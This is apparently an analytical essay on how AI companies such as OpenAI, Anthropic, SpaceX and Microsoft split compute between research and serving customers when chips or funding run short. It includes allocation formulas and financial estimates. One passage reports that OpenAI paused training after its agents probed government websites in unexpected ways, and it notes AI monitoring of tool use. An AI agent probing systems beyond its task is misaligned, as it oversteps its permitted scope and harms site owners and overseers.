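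Training and serving both need fast connections between chips. *Scaling Up Throughput-oriented LLM Inference Applications on Heterogeneous Opportunistic GPU Clusters* (2025) describes both as tightly coupled work that occupies large, fixed blocks of a cluster. But eight chips can hold a large model and answer requests, whereas a big pre-training run needs thousands. Training therefore benefits from having its chips in one data centre, as Ord notes, while serving can be spread over many.

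Switching a training centre to serving is therefore easier than assembling a large training run from scattered serving chips. Dean and Larsen's proposal for slowing AI development relies on this switch from training to serving. In their example, research that makes models more capable falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. Several companies can also use a large site at once. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), describes training Grok 5 at Colossus II while renting out capacity there and at the first Colossus to Anthropic.

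Serving chips can take on reinforcement learning more easily than other kinds of training because it resembles serving. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating attempts took over 70% of the time spent training two models as agents. The researchers, from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, built a system that generates these attempts on serving chips whenever customers leave them underused. It keeps both the model being trained and the model serving customers in each chip's memory, and gives customers priority.

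The serving chips may be in another data centre with a slow connection, and they need the updated model after every training step. But each step changes less than 5% of the parameters, so the system sends only those, which takes less than 20 seconds even over a slow link. Training ran 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as on systems with a fixed set of chips, and customers' response times stayed within their targets. Part of the gain came from having more chips. The tests used no more than 48 training chips and 64 serving chips, so they are weak evidence of how the system would perform with a million.

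### Using the quiet hours

Companies size their serving fleets for peak demand, so many of the chips are underused at other times. *DeltaServe* (2026), which describes a system for fine-tuning models on idle serving chips, puts the average load at about 60% of capacity. Gao and colleagues replayed a day of real traffic on eight chips and found that the chips used only 18.9% of their arithmetic capacity on average. The two figures are compatible because a chip can be busy answering requests while most of its arithmetic units wait for data from memory.

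If a company uses 30% of its fleet for serving and those chips run at 60% average load, 12% of the fleet is idle on average. Research has the other 70%, so using all the idle chips would give it about 17% more compute. If the company split its fleet evenly between serving and research, the gain would be 40%. Both figures are upper limits because some chips have to stay ready for bursts of traffic.

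How much chip time other work can borrow from serving depends on how quickly the chips can return to customers. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied a week of traffic on 1,100 chips that Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, uses for less popular models. If a paused model could resume within five seconds, other work could borrow about 38% of the chip time. If restarting took four minutes, the share fell below 8%, because too many customers would have to wait.

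The idle periods were also uneven in length. When chips were lent out after a one-minute wait, half of the periods lasted about a minute or less, and customers reclaimed each chip about 99 times a day. But stretches of more than an hour made up 59% of the idle time. Research that can pause and resume quickly can use nearly all of this time, but a large pre-training run can't, because it needs all its chips at once. Shi and colleagues call the 38% an idealised upper bound, and a company's flagship models probably leave less idle time than the little-used ones they studied.

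According to DeepSeek's own description, reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, the Chinese developer uses all the machines in its serving system for customers during the day and routinely moves some of them to research and training at night. A company with customers around the world would gain less from this schedule because its demand would fall less at night.

### Hour by hour, or only when the company sets budgets?

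In the ChinaTalk interview, Heim said that leading AI companies face constant internal competition for compute, which intensifies as AI becomes a commercial product. He wondered whether they run experiments at night, when fewer people use ChatGPT, and thought they probably use strategies like this. A ChinaTalk reader disagreed in a comment, saying that each research team at a top company gets a compute budget in advance and queues enough experiments to keep its chips almost fully busy, so compute can't move between research and serving so flexibly.

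Neither of them offered data. DeepSeek's schedule shows that a company can move chips between training and serving every day, but DeepSeek is much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic. Gao and colleagues partly support the reader's view, reporting that many AI organisations have separate clusters for training and serving, run by different teams.

The disagreement is mostly about timing. Research and serving still compete for a limited number of chips whenever the company sets their fixed budgets, even if it reassigns no chips in between. And if research teams always have experiments waiting, as the reader says, they could run them overnight on idle serving chips without any change to their budgets.

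## What should a company cut when outside money becomes scarce?

If a company loses outside funding while demand for its models still exceeds what it can supply, it should usually move some chips from research to serving customers. If customers are leaving too, those chips would sit idle in serving, so the company is better off keeping them on research, renting them out or ending payments for them. Two simplified calculations illustrate why.

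### The last chip in each use

A company that moves one chip from research to serving loses what the chip was adding to future models and gains what one more chip adds to current sales. If the gain is larger, the move is worthwhile and the company can consider moving another. Each move is worth less than the one before, because a sensible company serves its best-paying customers first and cuts its least promising experiments first. It should stop when one more chip would add as much value in research as in serving.

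Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, describes a process close to this in an interview transcribed in sozai.app's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. Each team explains what it would do with more compute, and the company compares the expected returns and can change the division fairly quickly. Rao says the chips Anthropic's own staff use to run its models could bring in billions of dollars of revenue, so the company must value that internal use at least as highly. He also says Anthropic reserves a minimum amount of compute for model development, even when that makes customers harder to serve. This minimum makes sense if falling behind the best models would destroy most of the value of research. But investors were giving Anthropic enormous sums in 2026, so it has not yet had to make this choice without their money.

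The rule can be written as a formula. Let s be the share of the fleet used for serving and r the share used for research, with s + r = 1. Suppose that serving is worth a × ln(s) now and that research is worth b × ln(r) after L years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm means that each doubling of chips adds the same value, so each extra chip adds less than the one before. The numbers a and b set how much serving and research matter to the company. If k is the cost of capital, the total value today is

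a × ln(s) + b × ln(r) ÷ (1 + k)^L

The last chip in serving is then worth a ÷ s, and the last chip in research is worth b ÷ (r × (1 + k)^L). Setting them equal gives

s ÷ r = (a/b) × (1 + k)^L

Suppose b is 1.5 times a and research pays off after two years. At a 10% cost of capital, serving should get about 45% of the fleet. If the cost of capital rises to 40%, serving's share should rise to 57%. Research's share would fall from 55% to 43%, so it would lose more than a fifth of its chips.

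The result depends heavily on how long research takes to pay off:

| Years until research pays off | Serving share at 10% cost of capital | Serving share at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 44% |
| 1 | 42% | 48% |
| 2 | 45% | 57% |
| 3 | 47% | 65% |

A rise in the cost of capital from 10% to 40% is extreme, given that even CoreWeave pays only 9.75% on its notes. Shareholders usually expect higher returns than lenders, but if the cost of capital doubled to 20%, serving's share in the two-year example would rise only from 45% to 49%. More expensive money therefore changes the division of computing power only slightly, but a company that can't raise money at any price has to make much larger changes.

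### Paying the bills without investors

Suppose now that a company has no savings and no outside money, so its customers have to pay for everything. Each dollar of serving compute brings in ρ dollars of revenue. If the whole fleet costs C dollars, serving costs s × C and earns ρ × s × C. To cover the cost of the fleet, the company needs

ρ × s × C ≥ C, or s ≥ 1/ρ

Research can therefore take at most 1 − 1/ρ of the compute budget. This ceiling equals the serving margin, because serving costs 1/ρ of every dollar of revenue. Without outside funding, a company with a serving margin of 60% can spend at most 60% of its compute budget on research.

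The chip analyst Dylan Patel described the same mechanism in an interview. A company that spends $10 on serving capacity and earns $50 from it can put the profit into training. In that example ρ is 5, so research could take up to 80% of the compute budget.

But the company also has to pay salaries, rent and marketing. If these other costs are h times the compute bill, serving has to earn enough to cover both, and the ceiling on research becomes

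r ≤ 1 − (1 + h)/ρ

If serving customers costs more than it brings in, moving chips to it makes the shortage of money worse. Anthropic spent $1.94 for every dollar of revenue in 2024, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), gu-log's summary of work by the research firm of that name. A company in that position should raise prices or limit low-priced use before it takes chips from research.

The ceiling can force a company to do less research than it would otherwise choose. In the two-year example with a 10% cost of capital, the company wants to use 55% of its fleet for research, but if ρ is 1.67, it can pay for only 40%. Without the ceiling, it would choose 40% only if its cost of capital were 50%, so running out of outside money can have the same effect as a very high interest rate.

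### Anthropic's ceiling in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Anthropic was far above its ceiling. By Epoch AI's estimates, its costs other than compute were $2.9 billion. For the first half of 2026, Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the whole compute bill. Parekh reports that Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion in those six months, not counting pay in shares, which uses no cash. These figures imply other costs of about $5.7 billion.

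| | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Serving compute | $2.7 billion | $2.4 billion |
| All compute | $6.8 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of serving compute (ρ) | 1.67 | 6.8 |
| Ceiling on research, compute bill only | 40% | 85% |
| Other costs | $2.9 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Ceiling on research, all costs | 14% | 76% |
| Research's actual share | 60% | about 73% |

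Even the 14% is generous, because it assumes that Anthropic could have more than doubled its 2025 sales at the same margin. With its actual sales, the $1.8 billion left after paying to serve customers would not have covered its other costs, even if it had done no research. The estimate of those other costs may include some pay in shares, but not enough to close the gap.

By the first half of 2026, Anthropic could pay for its research from sales, but its serving costs are uncertain. The economist Brad DeLong describes a lower estimate by SemiAnalysis, in which the serving margin rose from about 38% to over 70% within a year. At a 70% margin, the ceiling for research would be 51%, and research would have taken 45%. Anthropic stays below its ceiling under either estimate because its revenue covered all its costs, regardless of how the compute bill is split between research and serving.

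Anthropic had less room than these shares might suggest. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blames on expensive short-term compute and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Excluding share-based pay and the donation charges, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That margin amounts to a surplus of about $2.5 billion, which a 15% fall in revenue would have eliminated if costs were fixed.

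Anthropic's bills are also due to grow. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors, puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments before 2031 at $447.5 billion. After the first twelve months they average about $116 billion a year, well above the third quarter's revenue pace of $68 billion a year. If sales stopped growing, the ceiling would fall steeply as these bills came due. But Anthropic's cash and short-term investments would cover the first year's commitments almost twice over, so the company could go without outside money for a year or more before it had to take any chips from research.

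Smaller developers have less protection. Epoch AI's figures for the first three quarters of 2025 imply a serving margin of 28% at MiniMax, which spent 79% of its compute budget on research. Z.ai had a margin of 67% in the first half of that year but spent 95% on research. It would have had to sell about seven times as much at the same margin just to cover its compute bill from sales.

### Why pressure might favour customers

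Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). There are good but not decisive reasons to expect such pressure to shift chips towards serving customers.

The most obvious reason to cut research before serving is that serving brings in money sooner. A customer who pays by use brings in revenue almost immediately, while a new research idea may take years to reach a product. But some research produces results quickly. Rao says that new Claude models have sometimes been several times more efficient to serve than their predecessors, and that Anthropic makes further improvements between releases. In a cash shortage, an experiment that cuts the cost of serving within three months is nearly as useful as a new customer. Scarce money is therefore a much better reason to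 cut slow research than to cut research in general.

Lenders and shareholders also watch profits. A lender earns only the agreed interest, so it gains little from an excellent model in three years and loses a great deal if the company fails before then. Shareholders can see each quarter's results. According to Forlini, Anthropic tells them in its prospectus that it wants to keep improving its ratio of revenue to compute spending. That ratio fell from 2.08 to 1.72 between the second and third quarters of 2026. Moving chips from research to paying customers would raise the ratio immediately.

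Shareholders have a reason to want research too, because they are mostly buying future growth. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, calculated that Anthropic, which then had annualised revenue of $47 billion, would need $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify its valuation of $965 billion. It is hard to see how the company could grow that much if its models stopped improving. Shareholders also can't easily overrule Anthropic's management because, according to Mowshowitz, the founders will largely keep control of the company. Lenders have more power to press for cuts, since they can demand repayment.

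A company that turns away a small customer can lose far more revenue than the first sale, because the customer may not come back and could have become a large one. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, so customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. However, Sacra reports that many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model is best, so a better model can also bring customers back. The risk of losing a customer for good is greater if it builds its products around a rival's models after being turned away.

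### Why a company might protect research

A model's commercial lead fades quickly. *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the leading models, and that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. A company that stopped improving its models would soon have to cut its prices sharply or lose its customers. According to a summary by Stellar Moments, Amodei says that a company that stopped training would be profitable for two months and then obsolete. Two months seems too short for customers who have built their work around a model to switch, but he is probably right that the profits would not last.

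This is a strong argument against stopping research, but a company short of money may need to cut only a fifth of it. If all its rivals are short of money too, they will slow down, and its lead will last longer. But some rivals can pay for research out of other businesses. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to invest up to $185 billion in 2026, and Meta up to $135 billion, according to Fortune (2026). A credit squeeze that hurt only OpenAI and Anthropic would leave them trying to match competitors that had not cut anything.

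A company that cuts research to save money may also find money even harder to raise, because its next funding round may depend on its next model. Building or reserving a data centre takes one to two years, so the company has already ordered most of the chips it will use in the near future. How it uses those chips determines how impressive its technology looks when it asks investors to pay for the next data centres.

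But the company has to survive until that funding round, and investors look at sales as well as models. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, but its models and sales were both improving, so we can't tell from its history which mattered more to investors. If investors have lost interest in AI companies in general, a better model may not persuade them to invest.

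Take-or-pay contracts give a company another reason to continue research. The company must pay for the chips whether or not it uses them, so running experiments on them costs almost nothing extra as long as no customer or subtenant wants them. Spare chips can keep research going through a slump of a year or two, but they don't justify signing a new contract.

### A credit squeeze and a fall in demand

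In the formula for the best division, a credit squeeze increases serving's share by raising k, while a fall in demand reduces that share by lowering a, the value of serving. If the value of serving falls by a third while the cost of capital stays at 10%, serving's share in the two-year example drops from 45% to 35%.

This assumes that customers will return by the time the research pays off. If they stay away, future models will earn less too, so b also falls. If a and b fall in the same proportion, the best division doesn't change, and the company needs fewer chips.

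According to Stellar Moments, Amodei says that a company that overestimates demand ends up unprofitable but with plenty of compute for research, while one that underestimates it is profitable but short of compute.

The need to pay the bills complicates this. For example, a hypothetical company has to pay $10 billion a year for its fleet and $3 billion for everything else. Each dollar of compute used to serve customers earns $4. At first the company uses $3 billion of the fleet for serving, earns $12 billion from customers and raises the remaining $1 billion from investors. The table shows what happens if it loses the investors, if demand falls by 15%, or both, assuming it can sublet chips for half of what they cost.

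| Situation | Serving | Research | Sublet |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $3.0 billion | $7.0 billion | – |
| Investors leave, demand stays strong | $3.25 billion | $6.75 billion | – |
| Demand falls, savings cover the gap | $2.55 billion | $7.45 billion | – |
| Demand falls, no savings | $2.55 billion | $3.85 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Investors leave and demand falls, no savings | $2.55 billion | $1.85 billion | $5.6 billion |

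In the credit squeeze, the company has to find $1 billion, so it moves $250 million of compute to serving customers. If customers will buy the extra answers at the usual price, that compute earns four times its cost, and research loses less than 4% of its budget.

When demand falls, the company is $1.8 billion short and can't earn the money by serving more, because customers don't want more answers. If it has savings, it can use them to cover the shortfall and move the spare chips to research, which then has more compute than before. Without savings, it has to sublet $3.6 billion worth of chips to raise $1.8 billion, and research loses nearly half its budget. A fall in demand can therefore help research at first but harm it badly once the savings run out.

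If investors leave at the same time, research keeps about a quarter of its original budget. That combination is quite plausible, since investors often leave because sales are falling. Customer contracts would protect Anthropic only a little. In September 2026, they covered $13.8 billion of future revenue, about a fifth of the commitments due in the next twelve months, and some of that revenue may arrive after those twelve months.

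### Higher prices, short-term rentals and subletting

A company with more customers than it can serve can raise its prices before it moves any chips. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, raised its prices by 30% in February 2026 and still sold out, according to gu-log. If Anthropic had done the same in 2025 without losing sales, its ceiling on research, counting only the compute bill, would have risen from 40% to 54%.

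Competition can make it impossible to raise prices. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. If Anthropic had charged 20% less in the first half of the year and sold the same volume, the ceiling on research's share would have been 70%, slightly below the share research actually took. A price rise is most likely to work when rivals are also short of chips, because customers then have no cheaper alternative.

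Renting chips at short notice lets a company serve more customers without taking chips from research. The pool of chips is large, since even OpenAI used only about 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But the rent can take up most of the profit. Patel says Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt of serving capacity, against a basic cost of $10 million to $15 million. Cape Fear Advisors found that contracts of three to six months cost $40 million per megawatt a year. At that price, ρ falls to 1.25 at best, and each dollar spent on extra serving compute leaves at most 25 cents for research and other costs.

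High short-term rents also make research more expensive than the contract price of chips suggests. Suppose a company pays $12 million per megawatt for chips under a long contract, uses them for research, and rents others at $40 million per megawatt to serve customers. If it moved its own chips to serving, it could save the $40 million in rent. An experiment on those chips therefore has to be worth at least $40 million per megawatt to the company.

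Subletting brings in money even when a company can't find more customers. SpaceX rents compute to Anthropic, which is growing fast, and the two companies' deals from May to October 2026 cover as much as $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, according to Forlini. But in an industry-wide slump, tenants would be scarce and rents low. If the invented company could recover only a quarter of the cost of the chips it sublet, instead of half, it would have to sublet $7.2 billion worth of chips to cover the $1.8 billion gap, leaving $250 million for research.

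## What have companies done when computing power ran short?

Since 2023, AI companies that ran short of chips have limited what customers could use, closed a product and paid high prices for extra capacity. There is no clear public case of a company cutting research to free up computing power for its own customers, although outsiders would have trouble detecting one.

### OpenAI's priorities after GPT-5

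In November 2023, use of ChatGPT surged after OpenAI's first developer conference, and the company stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month plan. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the surge had "exceeded our capacity", as Osmonbekov recalls in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (2026).

OpenAI faced another surge in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 to nearly all its users. Altman said that traffic on its API, the service that connects other companies' software to its models, had about doubled in 24 hours, according to 9to5Mac (2025). ChatGPT users were also complaining about tighter usage limits. Altman warned of "capacity tradeoffs" and published the order in which OpenAI would meet demand, which The Stack, a technology news site, reproduced:

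1. Give paying ChatGPT users more total usage than they had before GPT-5.
2. Meet API demand up to the capacity already allocated and promised to customers, which left room for about 30% growth.
3. Improve the free version of ChatGPT.
4. Meet new API demand.

According to VentureBeat, the plan covered the next several months, and ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* reports that free users got no increase in their GPT-5 limits that week. OpenAI also limited an older model, GPT-4.5, to its most expensive subscriptions because, in Altman's words, "it costs a lot of GPUs".

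OpenAI put existing paying customers first. It put free users ahead of new API customers, even though the new API customers would have paid from the first day. OpenAI may have expected many free users to subscribe later, or it may have worried about losing them to rivals.

Research isn't on the list, most likely because OpenAI had already set aside chips for it and was dividing up only the rest. Altman's phrase "currently allocated capacity" suggests fixed budgets, as does the ChinaTalk reader's comment that research teams get their compute in advance. But Altman could have moved chips from research without saying so. OpenAI was also adding chips quickly, so it could have raised limits for paying users with new chips alone.

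### Closing Sora and pausing a subscription

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video-generation app, six months after launching it. It also decided not to offer video generation in ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) attributes the closure to heavy demand for compute, Sora's lack of profit and a possible stock market listing. Because Sora was unprofitable, it might have closed even if chips had been plentiful. It is unclear how many chips the closure freed, or whether they went to business customers or to research.

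OpenAI's shortage in September 2026 was clearer. The company first gave its new model, Astra, to a handful of business customers while it added capacity. Astra can operate a computer as a person would, and it uses up subscribers' allowances faster than OpenAI's previous flagship model. Once paying users had access, demand exceeded OpenAI's capacity. On 10 September the company stopped selling $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro subscriptions, though existing subscribers kept theirs. Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of product, said that this plan put the most strain on its systems and that pausing it was the "smallest step" that would keep access broad.

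The price of the most expensive plan, Pro, explains the decision to stop selling it. Pro included 20 times as much usage as Plus. If Plus still cost $20, Pro cost ten times as much, so a Pro subscriber who used the whole allowance brought in half as much money per unit of compute as a Plus subscriber who did the same.

OpenAI was selling the plan again by the end of September, at the same price but with half the usage, according to *OpenAI raivostutti maksavat asiakkaansa* (Pyyny, 2026), a report on a Finnish technology site. The change in effect doubled the price heavy users paid per unit of usage, bringing it level with that of Plus.

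### Did OpenAI's training pauses help customers?

OpenAI also paused its training twice in 2026 for safety reasons. The pauses freed research chips, and the company was turning customers away during the September pause.

The August pause lasted two weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had judged Astra, then unreleased, to be a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its own policy required it to pause development. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources towards safety during the pause, but the amount is unknown.

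Some of the new safety work also increased the computing power needed to serve customers. OpenAI began using AI systems to monitor Astra whenever it used tools, and Forkast reports that monitoring takes about 20% of the compute for the work it covers. OpenAI needs 25% more chips to answer the same requests if that 20% is a share of the total, or 20% more if it is added to the original compute. Forkast's figure is the only one available, so it is best treated as a rough guide.

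KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI paused again in September after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of the company's most capable models.

The $200 plan therefore returned during the training pause. The timing is the only evidence that OpenAI used the freed chips to reopen it, although a training centre can switch to serving fairly easily. Chips that were free for eleven days would have been a poor basis for selling subscriptions that customers might keep for months. There are two better explanations. With half the allowance, the same chips can support twice as many subscribers who use all of it. OpenAI was also expecting new capacity from the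 second half of 2026, under agreements with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom that cover a total of 26 gigawatts, according to Osmonbekov.

The pause may not have freed many chips. Suppose research and serving each used half of OpenAI's chips, and the paused work used a tenth of research compute, about the share that final training runs used in 2024. Stopping it would free 5% of the chips, enough to increase serving by 10%. The paused work could have used several times more compute than that, because it included models that OpenAI had not released. Even then, OpenAI may have given the chips to other experiments or to safety work, as it did at least partly in August.

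### Anthropic's usage limits and expensive chips

Anthropic planned for its revenue and usage to grow tenfold a year in early 2026, but in the first quarter they grew at an annual rate of 80-fold. Amodei gave these figures in May and said the growth had caused "difficulties with compute", according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Over a single quarter, usage grows 1.8-fold at the planned rate and threefold at the actual rate, so by the end of March demand was about 1.7 times what Anthropic had planned for.

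Anthropic limited how much its customers could use Claude, which frustrated many of them. Research probably accounted for 67 to 73% of its compute spending in the first half of the year. If capacity is roughly proportional to spending, moving a tenth of the research chips to customers would have increased serving capacity by 20 to 27%. Anthropic could therefore have relaxed the limits considerably and kept most of its research. It didn't, which fits Rao's statement that the company reserves a minimum amount of compute for model development even when customers are waiting. This is the best evidence that a leading company limited customers' use to protect research, though it depends on an uncertain estimate of the cost of serving.

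The company then looked for more chips, and in May it rented all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of capacity. Anthropic said the deal would let it raise customers' usage limits, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that these included the limits on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The deal may also have helped research. Anthropic has software that assigns work to different kinds of chips across its suppliers, so it could have moved some serving to Colossus and used the freed chips for experiments.

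By the third quarter, Anthropic was buying much of its computing power at high prices. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term commitments, which was 51% of its $9.9 billion compute bill. The SpaceX contract may account for much of this, since it costs $3.75 billion a quarter at the full rate and has a short notice period. But Anthropic may not classify the contract as short-term, because it can run until 2029.

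Anthropic was short of chips in that quarter but had plenty of money. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. The expensive chips pushed Anthropic from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss in the third, but it could easily afford the loss.

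The revenue lost to the shortage is hard to estimate. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%, possibly because it was turning customers away. But Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on customers' dislike of several Claude models and the strength of Astra, and mentions claims that use is seasonally low in the third quarter.

For the longer term, Anthropic signed up for much more capacity. It began leasing computing power in dedicated data centres that partners build and run, with five-year payments of $125.2 billion before interest, according to Forlini. Nolan suggests that the high price of short-term computing power helps explain these commitments.

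### SpaceX rents out its chips

SpaceX, which had bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, by contrast owned more chips than it was using. Analysts were pressing it to justify its valuation, and it began renting the unused capacity to other AI companies, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

| Tenant | Chips | Monthly rent | Rent per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 325,000 | $1.25 billion | about $5.30 |
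| Google | about 110,000 | $920 million | about $11.50 |
| Reflection | unknown | $150 million | unknown |

The hourly prices are simple averages. Google's rent also covers other components, and the chips it rents may be newer than Anthropic's, many of which are older models in Colossus 1. Both prices are well above the $2 per chip-hour that analysts often assume for an H100. Wccftech reports that Google's contract runs from October 2026 to June 2029 and that either side can end it with 90 days' notice.

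In mid-2026, Colossus 1 had more than 220,000 chips and Colossus 2, the newer site, had more than 550,000, according to Wccftech. The chips that Anthropic and Google rented equalled about 56% of that total. If Reflection paid a price per chip between theirs, it rented another 18,000 to 39,000, bringing the share to about 60%. SpaceX kept a larger share of its best hardware. Even if all the rented chips outside Colossus 1 were in Colossus 2, SpaceX kept more than half of that site, and it was probably adding chips before Google's contract began.

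Of the episodes here, this one comes closest to commercial pressure moving chips from a company's own research to paying customers, though the customers were other AI companies. SpaceX increased its income without finding more users for Grok, and its tenants could use the chips for research as well as for serving their own customers. It is less clear what Grok's developers lost. If the chips were idle, the developers lost only the chance to use them later, and SpaceX could take them back fairly quickly by giving 90 days' notice. Wccftech nevertheless reports that the decision to rent out part of Colossus 2 raised doubts about Grok's future.

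The shortage that made these rents possible didn't last long, and by late November Anthropic was returning chips.

### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft has given the clearest public account of how a large company divides new chips. In January 2026, demand for Azure, its cloud service, exceeded supply. Azure's customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with Microsoft's own AI products for the same hardware. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told investors on a call that new chips go first to meeting growing use of its Copilot products and then to research and product development. Azure customers get the rest, according to Microsoft's transcript.

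Hood also gave a rough idea of how much this slowed Azure's growth. Azure's revenue grew 39% in the last quarter of 2025. She said the figure "would have been over 40" if all the GPUs that Microsoft had installed since July had gone to Azure. The difference is small if she meant 41%, but she gave only a lower limit. Her estimate also left out the older chips that Microsoft was already using for its own products and research.

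Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the company wanted to divide scarce capacity so as to earn the most from customers over the whole time they stayed with it, rather than maximise just one business. He counted computing power for research as a long-term investment. This is close to the rule of comparing what the last chip adds in each use, except that Microsoft has a third use, renting chips to other companies.

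Hood described decisions about new chips as long-term, but she said efficiency gains had also let Microsoft "reallocate some capacity to Azure" and earn money from it in the same quarter. Microsoft therefore put research ahead of some paying customers when it planned its fleet, but cloud customers still benefited when efficiency gains freed capacity.

Microsoft had plenty of money throughout. It spent $37.5 billion on equipment and buildings in the quarter, about two thirds of it on short-lived hardware such as chips, and its operations brought in $35.8 billion in cash. Anthropic warned that its cloud suppliers might put their own needs first. Microsoft was already doing this with new chips, although it still had to honour its contracts.

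The main sign of Google's shortage is its decision to rent computing power from SpaceX. Google designs its own AI chips and sells access to them, yet it agreed to pay SpaceX, a competitor, about $11 billion a year to use Nvidia hardware. It isn't clear from the contract whether the rented chips will be used for Google's own users, its cloud customers or its researchers.

### Companies with few chips

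A small developer is less able to protect both research and customer service when computing power runs short. Z.ai raised its prices in February 2026 and still sold out, so both higher prices and a lack of capacity limited what customers could buy. The company had earlier spent nearly all of its compute budget on research. If that share later fell, the cause could be growing sales rather than a cut in research. A developer with few chips can also move machines from serving customers to research at night, as DeepSeek does, but this helps only if demand drops enough overnight.

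Reflection, an American startup that develops open models, responded by paying for more computing power. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that it agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month from July 2026 for chips to train its models. At that rate, it spends as much in six weeks as Z.ai spent on research compute in a year. After the first three months, Reflection can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. This lets it cut the expense within a few months if investors stop supporting it, but doing so could leave it with very little compute for research.

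### Who gave way?

| Company and period | What was scarce | Who lost | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Chips | New API customers | Paying ChatGPT users |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Chips and profit | Sora users | Unknown |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Chips for Astra | New $200 subscribers | Other paying users |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | Chips | Customers who reached usage limits | Research, probably |
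| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | Cheap long-term capacity | Shareholders, through lower profit | Customers, and perhaps research |
| Microsoft, July–December 2025 | Chips | Azure customers | Copilot users and research |
| SpaceX, from May 2026 | Users for its own chips | Its AI lab, possibly | Anthropic, Google and Reflection |

When chips were short, companies rationed computing power to some customers to protect others. Existing paying customers usually fared best, and new or unprofitable ones worst. Microsoft and probably Anthropic also put research ahead of some people willing to pay.

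This record almost certainly understates how much computing power research teams gave up. A company has to tell customers when it lowers a limit or closes a plan, and those customers complain in public. When a research team gets 10% fewer chips than it asked for, only its colleagues know. The public record would therefore look much the same if companies had rationed research and customers equally. Anthropic's spending figures are better evidence because they cover both uses, but they span half a year and might not reveal a cut that lasted only weeks.

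Companies' growing supply of chips also makes it hard to tell which teams lost out, since research can get a smaller share of the chips and still have more than before. Researchers may be short of computing power only in the sense that they could use more, which is nearly always true.

### Why a shortage of money would be different

These episodes are weak evidence of what a company would do if its investors left. Anthropic could pay more for chips when they were scarce, and it had enough cash to accept a loss for a quarter or longer. A company without money could not rent expensive chips to serve customers while keeping its own for research. It would have to move chips from one use to the other or give some up.

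During the 2026 shortages, companies had more demand than they could meet, and investors were willing to fund research that might not earn anything for years, so Anthropic could turn away a customer and still pay its bills. A company that needed that customer's money to pay for its computing hardware might serve the customer instead, even if it valued research just as highly.

A company short of money rather than computing power would probably do some of the same things. It would have even more reason to limit free users, close unprofitable products and charge more for heavy use, as OpenAI did with its $200 plan. These steps could protect research for a while, because they free chips or bring in money without reducing the number of experiments.

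SpaceX's rentals may be a better guide, since financial pressure contributed to them and the chips went to paying tenants. But SpaceX had spare chips and found tenants during a severe shortage, which a company in an industry-wide slump could not count on. The startups that were renting out unneeded servers in late November 2026 were closer to that position, but the brokers who described them didn't say whether they had also cut research.

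## Inside the research budget, do large training runs or experiments give way first?

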